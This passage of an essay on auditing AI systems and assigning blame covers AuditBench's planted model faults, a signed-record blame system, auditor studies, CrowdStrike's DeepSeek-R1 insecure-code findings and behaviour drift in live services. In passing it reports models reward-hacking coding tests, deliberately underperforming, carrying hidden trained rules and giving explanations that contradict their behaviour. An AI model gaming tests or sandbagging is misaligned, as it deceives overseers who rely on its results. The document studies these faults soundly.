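An accidental fault in the project illustrates the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In 2,240 of them, the model continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. All but five of these transcripts came from KTO-trained models. The researchers traced the behaviour to a bug in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses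 flagged for invented replies in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false positives.

The transcripts alone revealed the symptom. To establish the cause, the researchers compared models whose training they knew, inspected the data, and repeated the training without the bug. An outsider with access to only one of the models would have seen the invented replies, but could just as plausibly have blamed the serving software for not cutting off the answer.

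Ordinary customers also lack the tools that did best, because many commercial services do not let them prefill an answer, sample a user's message or complete raw text. The librarian's position is closer to that of the agent with chat alone, which scored 35.5%. Even that figure overstates her chances, because the agent knew that there was something to find, had ten guesses, and faced a model with no host, filter or router around it.

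The white-box tools gave the agent much less than full access would. Three of the five returned a fixed analysis of 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't apply them to a question of its own. No set of tools let it fine-tune the model or read the training data. The agent also made poor use of the tools it had. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the results the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, picked up features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. They also cite an exercise with human teams in which black-box access was not enough to identify models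 that deliberately did badly on tests.

It is also unclear whether planted behaviours resemble the faults of real products. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make their models easier to audit than one whose fault arose by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. In one of the two other collections of planted behaviours they re-examined, each model followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The makers had trained these models to answer only yes or no, and when an auditor asked one for its reasons, it gave none.

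Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method and compared the old and new versions using the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers. The tool improved most at recovering the hidden rule in the models that had regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, and Wang and colleagues did not re-examine AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their own models and found that these kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions. Still, a low score for an internal tool may partly reflect damage that the researchers did when they planted the behaviour.

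AuditBench therefore gives good reason to think that an outsider with generous query access can often discover what a model does. Every fault in the benchmark came from training, so it doesn't test whether the outsider could tell a trained habit from a hidden instruction or a filter.

### Calculating blame from signed records

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system, also called Audita, meant to calculate blame in groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that give one another instructions. The system needs a record of messages and a register of duties, both in place before anything goes wrong. In the record, each party signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. Cryptographic seals make later changes to the record detectable. The register contains duties such as a supervisor's duty to order a halt when somebody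 walks into a robot's path.

After a harmful event, the system works through the record as follows:

1. It discards messages whose intended effects never reached the harm. A dangerous command that somebody cancelled in time can't have caused the accident.
2. It searches for minimal sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. It treats a required message that nobody sent as a possible cause too.
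3. It reruns the events with each such set removed, to check that the harm really would not have happened.
4. It checks whether the parties involved breached a registered duty. A party is culpable only if it both breached a duty and contributed to the harm.

In the scenarios that Du and Chen consider, a party's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains one of its messages. Suppose again that the vendor's model and the host's filter would each have refused on their own. The user gets an answer only if both refusals are removed, so the smallest set has two members and each party gets a degree of ½. The degrees need not add up to 1. If a robot hits a worker because it was moving and its supervisor failed to halt it, changing either fact would have prevented the accident, so the supervisor and whoever ordered the movement each get a degree of 1.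 But only the supervisor is culpable, because only the supervisor breached a duty.

Here the breach of a registered duty takes the place of proof that the party knew, or should have known, of the risk.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly, with the same weights and settings. If a model runs on a vendor's servers and they cannot fix its behaviour, they can only repeat the run many times and report a statistical result.
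- The parties influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility disappeared from view, although nobody received more blame than they deserved.
- Nobody steals a signing key, so a signature shows who sent the message. The key's owner may still behave as badly as they like.

Du and Chen tested Audita by introducing faults into a team of language-model agents that solved mathematics problems. They measured error as the total difference between the responsibility a method assigned to each agent and the correct amount. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170, or 0.159 in a version that was not given the right answers to the problems. The best competing method, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, had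 an error of 0.223.

Audita's roughly threefold improvement over the language-model judge is partly due to how the correct answers were defined. Du and Chen derive the correct amounts of responsibility from the same theory of graded responsibility and duty that Audita applies. By that theory, at least 95% of the failures had two responsible agents, so a judge that names one culprit cannot get those cases fully right. Audita's score also depends heavily on the duties, and its error rose to 0.408 without them.

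### Judges that always find a culprit

For further tests, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a robot facility. They based most of the accident patterns on 42 public records of real robot accidents. Audita assigned responsibility correctly in every type of accident. This mainly confirms that it calculates what its definitions require, so the results for language-model judges are more informative.

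In 300 of the simulated accidents, an outside event caused the harm and nobody was responsible. Audita blamed no one, but the judges named somebody in every run, in all three formats that Du and Chen tried, even though the prompt listed "NONE" as a possible answer. Du and Chen's main model was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and newer models may be better at identifying cases where nobody is at fault.

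The judges also struggled when the fault was a failure to act. In 74 accidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because the supervisor had not ordered the required halt, though every command actually given was in order. When the prompt did not list the supervisor among the candidates, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs. This is a serious weakness for complaints about closed models, because a vendor's fault may well be a test that it never ran, and a log of what the chatbot said would not show that.

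When Du and Chen then changed only the standard of duty and kept the facts of their cases the same, the verdict on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases. Using this method to judge a language-model vendor would therefore require writing down the vendor's duties first, and the wording could decide the result. For example, a vendor that never looked for unequal refusals between countries would be at fault under a duty to test for them, but not under a duty to fix the ones it knows about.

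### When the vendor keeps or hands over no record

Most of Audita's advantage over a judge depends on the cooperation of the parties that might be at fault. If a vendor keeps no signed record, an investigator has only ordinary logs, which nobody can rerun or verify. Du and Chen tested a reduced version of their method on 184 such logs from an existing benchmark. It identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while the judges, using the same model, did so in 41.3% to 51.1%. Du and Chen claim only that their method is not inferior on these logs.

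Investigators are better off if the vendor sealed its record and later deletes part of it. The seals show that a message is missing and who wrote it, and Audita then reports a range instead of a single figure. If the model and the filter would each have refused, and the vendor deletes the evidence of the model's refusal, the host's degree of responsibility changes from ½ to somewhere between ½ and 1. The deletion doesn't clear the vendor, because the seals identify the missing message as the vendor's, but it does make the verdict less certain. A court or regulator would still have to decide how to treat a party that destroyed evidence. Refusing to hand over the record would create much the same uncertainty. A vendor that never sealed anything can't be identified this way, because there is no sealed list in which a gap could appear.

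Even a complete record would contain only messages. It could show that the vendor's model refused before the host's filter acted, which would settle the dispute between the two companies. It would not contain the decision, perhaps a year earlier, to train the model that way. Du and Chen also leave out harms that build up without any single harmful event. Each refusal is an event, but the librarian is complaining about the difference between forty refusals and three, so she would first have to define how large a difference counts as harm.

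All of this evidence comes from simulations and from language models solving mathematics problems. Du and Chen have not yet tried the method on physical robots or in a working commercial system.

### When companies report their own conclusions

Companies that share a system tend to file separate reports of what they saw and what they think went wrong, and rarely share a full record of it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated an investigation that has to rely on such reports.

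In Arslan's experiment, six AI agents handled the steps of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to delivering to a shop. Depending on the version, the agents belonged to one, three or six companies, and each could use only the information available at its own step. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each case had a matching case with no defect. An agent that noticed something could raise an alarm, describe the problem and name the step where it suspected the fault began. He ran the experiment once with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents and once with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run took 345,600 requests.

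He preregistered the hypothesis that agents who shared responsibility for raising the alarm would do so less reliably than agents with individual responsibility, and that this gap would widen as more companies took part. The data did not support it. His more striking results come from analyses he labels descriptive or exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be.

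In these analyses, a separate language model acted as auditor and tried to identify the step where the defect had entered. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reports, none of the agents named the true step in well over half of the cases. In those cases the auditor was right 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five steps. It was right 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents for the same cases instead of the reports. The documents contained the evidence, but the auditor adopted the agents' mistaken suspicions when it read their reports.

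To test this explanation, Arslan deleted one line from each report, the one that named the suspected step, and left the rest unchanged.

| Agents that wrote the reports | Had any agent named the true step? | Auditor correct, with the line | Auditor correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
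| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the line helped the auditor when the agents were wrong and hurt it when they were right. The overall effect depends on the size of the gain and the loss, and on how often the agents are wrong. With either model's figures, deletion helps overall if the agents suspect the wrong step in more than about a quarter of cases. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can work without the conclusions.

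Wrong suggestions also reduced the accuracy of stronger auditors. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deleting the line raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points when the agents were wrong. In a second simulation, in which several vendors built and tested software, the gains were 47.7 and 61.1 points, and accuracy did not clearly fall when the agents were right.

Arslan also tested the auditor on cases with no defect, using a prompt that allowed for this possibility. When all six agents stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody in any of 7,996 cases. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini's reports and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5's. An earlier prompt wrongly stated that there was a defect, and the auditor accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3% of the silent cases, respectively.

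CulpaBench's judges blamed somebody every time, while the auditor in Arslan's silent cases accused nobody. In CulpaBench an accident had happened, but in the silent cases nothing had gone wrong and no report suggested otherwise. The studies used different models and tasks, so any common explanation is tentative, but language models may tend to name a culprit when the material in front of them implies that there is one. A complaint always implies this, so if the librarian pasted hers into a chatbot and asked who was at fault, she would probably get a name, and she should give it little weight.

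Arslan's companies are artificial in ways that matter for assigning blame. The agents had no money or reputation at stake, whereas a real vendor has a reason to suspect somebody else's component. Real engineers also know their own systems far better than these agents knew theirs, so their conclusions might be more reliable. The auditors were all language models, and Arslan makes no claim about how human investigators would behave. The results are still a reason for caution about agreement in real investigations, because a vendor, a host and an automated auditor that all blame the library's settings may be repeating one company's opinion.

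### What the librarian would still need

The librarian has already detected the problem, but none of these experiments suggests that better questions would let her identify who is at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues explained their unplanned bug by examining the training data and retraining the models, and Audita confirms a cause by rerunning the events without it. To explain the refusals, she would need the vendor or the host to do something similar with the chatbot, or to let an independent investigator do it. To assign blame, she would also need a duty that was in force before the refusals happened, and records of what each company saw and did that don't depend on that company's view of who was responsible. The companies she suspects hold most of this material.

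## Prompt experiments and open models used as stand-ins

Without those records, the librarian can still change what she sends to the chatbot and see how the refusals change. She can also ask other models her questions, including open-weight ones whose internals researchers can examine. How much she learns depends on her control levers, meaning anything an outsider can change to test or correct a system's behaviour.

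### The control levers that vendors offer

Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer writes the whole input, including the system prompt. She sets the temperature, and she can normally get the same answer twice by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random picks. She can also read the log-probability of every token, prefill the answer, and keep one snapshot of the model for as long as she likes.

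Customers of a closed model can use only the controls its vendor exposes, and some vendors have been removing them. Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the temperature unset, and requests with a prefilled answer return an error. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the previous version accepts only a temperature of 1.0. An article republished by O'Reilly reports that Google returns log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, Anthropic has never offered them, and OpenAI has dropped them for its GPT-5 models. However, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* did get some from GPT-5.1.

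Many current models write out reasoning steps before they answer. Developers can usually adjust how much reasoning a model writes, but they can't always turn it off. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, they can turn it off on Claude Opus 5, except at the highest effort levels, but not on Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's flagship has five levels, from "low" to "max", according to *GPT-6 Astra*, while the company's faster GPT-6.1 Terra also has a "none" setting. OpenAI lists dated snapshots of some older models, with the dates it will shut them down.

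| Control lever | What changing it can show | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which feature of a question changes the answer | Every service |
| System prompt | How much the deployer's own instructions matter | Developers can write one; users of a finished product usually can't |
| Temperature | How far random picks explain varying answers | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2: no; OpenAI: depends on the model |
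| Seed | Whether two answers differ only by the draw | Open-weight models; elsewhere, testers can repeat each question many times instead |
| Log-probabilities | How close the model came to answering differently | Google: top 20 tokens; Anthropic: none; OpenAI: few or none since GPT-5 |
| Prefilling | Whether the model will continue an answer it wouldn't begin | Anthropic: not since Claude 4.6 |
| Reasoning settings | Whether the behaviour depends on the reasoning steps | Claude Fable 5.2: five levels, never off; GPT-6 Astra: five levels; GPT-6.1 Terra: five levels or none |
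| Version | Whether the behaviour came with a particular snapshot | OpenAI: dated snapshots of some older models; GPT-6 Astra's default snapshot has no date in its name |

OpenAI warns in its developer reference page *Create chat completion* that the settings a model accepts can differ, particularly among newer reasoning models. A tester who doesn't check them can easily misread the results. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors' models, a request that sets a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 succeeds, but the setting has no effect. Someone who lowered the temperature there and found that the answers varied as much as before might wrongly conclude that chance played no part in the variation. Default settings can also mislead testers. Claude Fable 5.2 reasons at "high" effort by default and GPT-6.1 Terra at "medium",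 so comparing them at their defaults changes the amount of reasoning as well as the model.

Vendors have reasons to withhold these features. Log-probabilities and full reasoning make it easier for a competitor to train a copy, and prefilling helps attackers get round a model's refusals. The O'Reilly article accepts that both risks are real but argues that withholding the features is a policy choice, since they cost almost nothing to provide and a vendor could screen prefilled text with the classifiers it already runs on prompts. Withholding prefilling clearly makes it harder to assign blame, since scaffolded prefilling was among the most successful tools in AuditBench.

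### Changing one feature at a time

An outside tester can control only the prompt, but that is enough for a matched-prompt experiment. The tester writes pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature. She sends each prompt several times in shuffled order, always in a new conversation, and compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without the feature. Since she decided which prompts would contain the feature, nothing else should differ systematically between the two groups. If the rates differ by more than chance allows, the feature caused the difference.

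The librarian's first test had this form, but a country's name is associated with many things, such as an alphabet, a government and perhaps a war. She can separate some of these by varying two features at once. Suppose she adds a hundred questions about each country's cooking and gets these invented results.

| Refusals per hundred questions | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 40 | 3 |
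| Cooking | 2 | 1 |

Changing the country changes the number of refusals by 37 when the subject is elections and by 1 when it is cooking. The difference of 36 comes from the combination of country and subject. This is evidence against some explanations, because a filter that blocked every mention of A would also have blocked the recipes, as would a bug triggered by A's alphabet if the recipes contained it.

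But a filter for A's politics, a hidden instruction, or a habit from training would each produce exactly this table. The experiment identifies a cause in the input, while blame depends on how somebody built the system that responds to it. More prompt pairs will narrow down the trigger, but they can't distinguish between differently built systems that give the same answers.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

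A matched-prompt experiment is more informative if the tester also controls the system around the model. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reports such an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the full model directly rather than through DeepSeek's app or developer service, either of which might have added filters.

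The experimenters wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They added a phrase describing the customer, a phrase with a political association, both, or neither, for instance "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these phrases was relevant to the task. Many were politically harmless, such as "for a healthcare provider" or "based in the USA", which helps to show whether any extra words would have the same effect. With 121 versions of the system prompt, 50 tasks and five repeats, each model received 30,250 requests. Another language model then scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A human checked 85 of the scores and found that the scoring model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

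DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike rounds this rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, up to "almost 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

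The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty tasks with five repeats make 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about three times in a hundred. Three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among 120 comparisons with the baseline, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it allowed for this. The example it chose to report also seems to be among the largest effects, so the typical effect is probably smaller. The stronger evidence is that the phrases with significant effects included several that the Chinese authorities would consider sensitive, since chance would not favor such phrases.

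The refusals are more convincing. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike could read the model's reasoning and found that it often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes after a remark that the group was sensitive, but the model then declined in a single sentence. There was no filter between the model and the testers, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

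Open weights therefore let the testers rule out several of the explanations that the librarian has to consider. They wrote the system prompt themselves, and no vendor's filter or router was involved. That left training, but weights contain no record of the examples that shaped them or of why anyone chose those examples. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the code got worse.

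One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for certain groups. That would be sabotage, and the company would be fully to blame, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely. CrowdStrike finds it more plausible that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Communist Party's values, as Chinese rules on generative AI require, and that this accidentally made its code worse. The model might have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association might then have affected everything it wrote for those groups. CrowdStrike connects this with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks.

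If that is right, DeepSeek intended the political training but not its effect on code, and its fault depends on whether it should have looked for side effects. The law would partly excuse the training, but not the failure to test for side effects. A third possibility, which CrowdStrike doesn't raise, is that the associations came from ordinary internet text without any decision by DeepSeek. The company would then be even less at fault, at least until CrowdStrike published its results in November 2025. Since then, neither DeepSeek nor a business that offers the model for coding can easily claim that nobody could have known about the problem.

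CrowdStrike found the same biases, often more extreme, in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This suggests that a developer who trains a model on the answers of another company's model can unknowingly copy its faults.

### Comparing vendors and hosts

Most closed models have no open copy to test, but an outsider can still check whether other companies' models behave the same way. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this. They put the same questions to eight systems and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A system's score is the average distance between its answers and those of the other seven. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, also graded the answers for evasiveness,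 refusal and slanted framing.

Two of the eight systems were DeepSeek-R1, one served by DeepSeek and the other by AWS. Another two were Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, and Meta AI Chat, Meta's chatbot built on Llama 4. The last column shows how many points higher a system scored than the others on a ten-point scale, where higher means more evasive or slanted.

| Questions | System | Distance from the others | The others' own distance | Points above the others (GPT-5.2 / Gemini) |
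|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on sensitive Chinese topics | DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 6 / 7 |
| The same | DeepSeek-R1 from AWS | 0.0286 | 0.0318 | −0.5 / 0 |
| 100 on sensitive US topics | DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0 / 0 |
| 50 on sensitive topics about Meta | Meta AI Chat | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 2.75 / 2.5 |
| The same | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0303 | 0.0344 | 0 / 0 |

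The comparison between hosts helps most in assigning blame. If DeepSeek and AWS serve the same weights, the evasive answers about China come from something DeepSeek's service adds, such as a filter or a system prompt. If the weights differ despite the shared name, DeepSeek still chose the ones on its own service. DeepSeek is responsible in either case, although nobody outside the company knows which component causes the evasion. This inference assumes that AWS did nothing to make its copy more forthcoming.

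This is compatible with CrowdStrike's finding that the weights themselves contain a political bias, because Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked direct questions about politics, while CrowdStrike asked for code and mentioned politics in passing. A model can discuss Tibet much as its competitors do and still write worse programs for a customer there. Together, the results suggest that DeepSeek's product has at least two separate sources of political behaviour, and that a test of one would miss the other.

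The librarian can use the same method even though her model is closed, because several vendors also sell their models through hosts. If the vendor's own service answers her questions and the host's version of the same snapshot refuses them, that is evidence that the host is responsible for the refusals.

Differences from other companies' models are harder to interpret. On the questions about the United States, the embedding test also flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI Chat as different from the rest. Neither grader found anything evasive in either model's answers, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute the result to style. They treat the embedding score as a first screening that the graders have to confirm.

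The result also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Most of the other systems came from Western developers, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a comparison with Chinese models could have turned out differently. A bias that all eight systems shared would not show up, just as the librarian's chatbot would look normal if every chatbot on the market refused questions about A's elections.

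Arbabi and Kerschbaum say they study policies that vendors introduce intentionally, but their test measures only how far a system deviates. They say it isn't meant to establish intent or to judge whether a policy is legitimate. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model on answers to the China questions, some from DeepSeek's service and the rest from Claude. The larger DeepSeek's share, the more the model deviated. A developer who bought such data and didn't read it would therefore get an evasive model without having decided to censor anything.

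Still, comparing models can help show whether the vendor could have prevented the behaviour, which is a requirement for fault. If seven other vendors' models answer the questions about A, the librarian's vendor will find it hard to argue that such refusals are an unavoidable result of how language models work. But it could reply that the other vendors accept risks that it does not, or that a law applies to it and not to them.

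### Open models as surrogates

Researchers can also study an open-weight model as a surrogate for a closed one. They find out what drives the surrogate's answers and assume that the closed model works in much the same way. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta measured how safe this assumption is.

Their main test was BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage of text. The model has to answer "true" or "false", and its leaning is the log-odds:

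ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

To see what the answer depends on, they deleted one sentence of the prompt and calculated the log-odds again. The change is that sentence's attribution:

Δℓ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

Suppose two models both give "true" a probability of 80% and "false" 20%, so that ℓ is 1.39 for each. Deleting the sentence lowers the probability of "true" to 50% in the first model and 75% in the second, so the sentence's attribution is 1.39 in the first and 0.29 in the second. The first model's answer depended far more on the sentence, even though both models gave the same answer with the same confidence.

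Chlenski and colleagues then define two measures of how well a surrogate S represents a target T:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ of S, ℓ of T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ of S, Δℓ of T)

Here r² is the squared correlation between the two sets of numbers, which is 0 when they have no linear relationship and 1 when either predicts the other perfectly. The first measure compares the models over all prompts and the second over all deletions.

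One study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 prompts, with 27,516 deletions. The median agreement across all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Random noise explains very little of this shortfall, because even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.168.

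Accuracy also helps explain why models' predictions agree more than their attributions. Good models mostly get BoolQ right, so their log-odds fall into the same two groups, and this alone produces a high correlation. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer is "true", the median correlations were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For "false" they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed better than predictions, though the researchers present this only as a diagnostic because it selects questions by their result. It is safer to conclude that agreement on answers is poor evidence of agreement on what produced them, and that a surrogate is at best a moderately good guide to what produced a closed model's answers.

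Looking inside the surrogate doesn't necessarily help. The open models' attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input, were almost the same from one model to the next (median 0.904). Yet they predicted almost nothing about which sentences drove another model's answers (median 0.002). An auditor could see a surrogate attending closely to the name of country A and correctly infer that the closed model does too, but still not know whether the name causes the refusals.

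Surrogates did better when the evidence in the prompt was clear-cut. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open-weight model, to guess which sentence of the passage had influenced GPT-4o most. On the one-third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for picking at random and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

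All of this depends on log-probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which didn't provide them to users. Researchers can still study an open model and claim that Claude works the same way, but outsiders can't check that claim by this method. The vendor could make the check possible by providing log-probabilities, without releasing any weights.

Surrogates are useful for studying tendencies that most models share, such as relying on an obviously relevant sentence. They are less useful for assigning blame, because another company's model is likely to lack a fault that one company's training introduced. If an open model answers the librarian's questions about A, she learns nothing about why hers refuses, and if it refuses too, the two refusals may have different causes. A surrogate also lacks the vendor's filter and hidden instructions.

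### Asking the model why

The chatbot's own explanation of why it refused is not reliable evidence of the cause. If the librarian asked, it would probably give a fluent and reasonable answer, such as that it avoids commenting on elections that are still in dispute. But a language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text. Its training rewards explanations that sound right, and it has no record of its earlier computation to draw on. If the host's filter blocked the question, the model took no part in the decision it is explaining.

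CrowdStrike's experiment shows that a model's words can contradict its behaviour. On the Falun Gong tasks, DeepSeek-R1 often planned the work in detail in its reasoning and then refused to do it. When it wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, it claimed to have followed "PayPal's best practices", but the code was invalid and contained passwords in plain view. CrowdStrike doesn't report how often the reasoning and the answer diverged. The closest available measure is Mason and Anand's 2026 finding that models' stated confidence was a worse guide than guessing.

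Outsiders can't even make CrowdStrike's comparison for closed models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, according to the O'Reilly article, so a reader can't tell whether the original reasoning contained a mistake or the summary left something out.

Access to a model's internals allows a better check on its account of itself, but only if the researcher intervenes. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were active while an open model answered 54 moral questions. About 5% of the recorded neurons had descriptions related to ethics. They warn against inferring from this that the model's moral arguments are mostly for show, because a few neurons can determine a decision and a very active one may contribute nothing to it. To find out, a researcher would have to change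 the neurons' activity and see whether the answer changes, as a matched-prompt experiment does with the prompt.

A model's explanation can still suggest what to test. If the chatbot says that it avoids disputed elections, the librarian can ask about a disputed election in B and an undisputed one in A. If it answers the question about the disputed election and refuses the other, she can reject the explanation. If it refuses only questions about disputed elections, she has a better description of what triggers the refusals, but she still doesn't know who put the trigger there.

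## Repeated measurement of live services

So far the librarian has compared prompts and models at roughly one point in time. She could also send the same questions every week, which might show her when the answers changed. Suppose the chatbot refused 4% of questions about A until the middle of May and 40% afterwards. Behavior the model has had since its release can't explain the rise on its own, so she can ask who changed something in May.

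Answers also vary when nobody changes anything. If the chatbot refuses 40 of 100 questions on average, and does so independently for each question, the weekly count of refusals has a standard deviation of at most about five. A rise from 40 to 46 is therefore little evidence of a change, but a rise to 65 is strong evidence. Anyone monitoring a service has to measure its ordinary variation before they can recognise an unusual result.

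### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, ran the prime-number test that Michaelov and colleagues cite. The draft that first attracted attention used 500 numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The researchers also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent the answers, unedited, to a website that tests code. The site accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. The study seemed to confirm what many users already suspected, that OpenAI was degrading GPT-4 to save money. The company denied doing so.

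In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the tests did not show that GPT-4 had become worse. All 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed. In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, so the website rejected the code. Chen and colleagues later stripped out the extra text and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June.

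Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, and its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Vendors then adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat often. A change in behaviour can therefore lower a test score without any loss of capability.

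The critics may have overstated their objection about the primes. The final version of the study also tested composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% if primes and composites were equally common, so the March version seems to have done better than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites were unusually hard because none had a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version's tendency to ignore an instruction to reason step by step, which would again be a change in behaviour.

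The difference between lost capability and changed behaviour may not matter much to a customer, since a product that depends on unformatted code breaks either way. It matters more for fault. A lost capability would fit the accusation that OpenAI was secretly selling a cheaper model, while changed behaviour fits an update with side effects. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't alleging deliberate degradation. OpenAI had written that some tasks might get worse while most measures improved, so it knew of the general risk, though not necessarily of these particular failures.

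The most useful part of the study for later monitoring was its comparison of changes between versions with the ordinary variation within each version. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, it changed only 2.8% of its answers in March and 7.0% in June, so chance could not account for the difference between versions. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions directly in June, 5% instead of 21%, and replaced its paragraph-long refusals with a one-line apology. Chen and colleagues suspected a stronger safety layer but couldn't check. OpenAI had openly released the two versions as different, so the researchers knew the company had made a change but didn't know what it was.

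### Tracking log-probabilities

Running hundreds of questions every day is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper test for services that report log-probabilities. An update to a model usually changes all its parameters, so it should slightly change the log-probabilities for almost any prompt, even one unrelated to the update, such as the single letter "x" used in the test.

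1. Send the prompt several times and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this later with the same number of requests.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, assign it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probabilities within each period, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
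5. Pool the replies, divide them at random into two equal groups many times, and recalculate S each time. The share of random divisions with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value. A small p-value means that ordinary variation would seldom produce such a gap.

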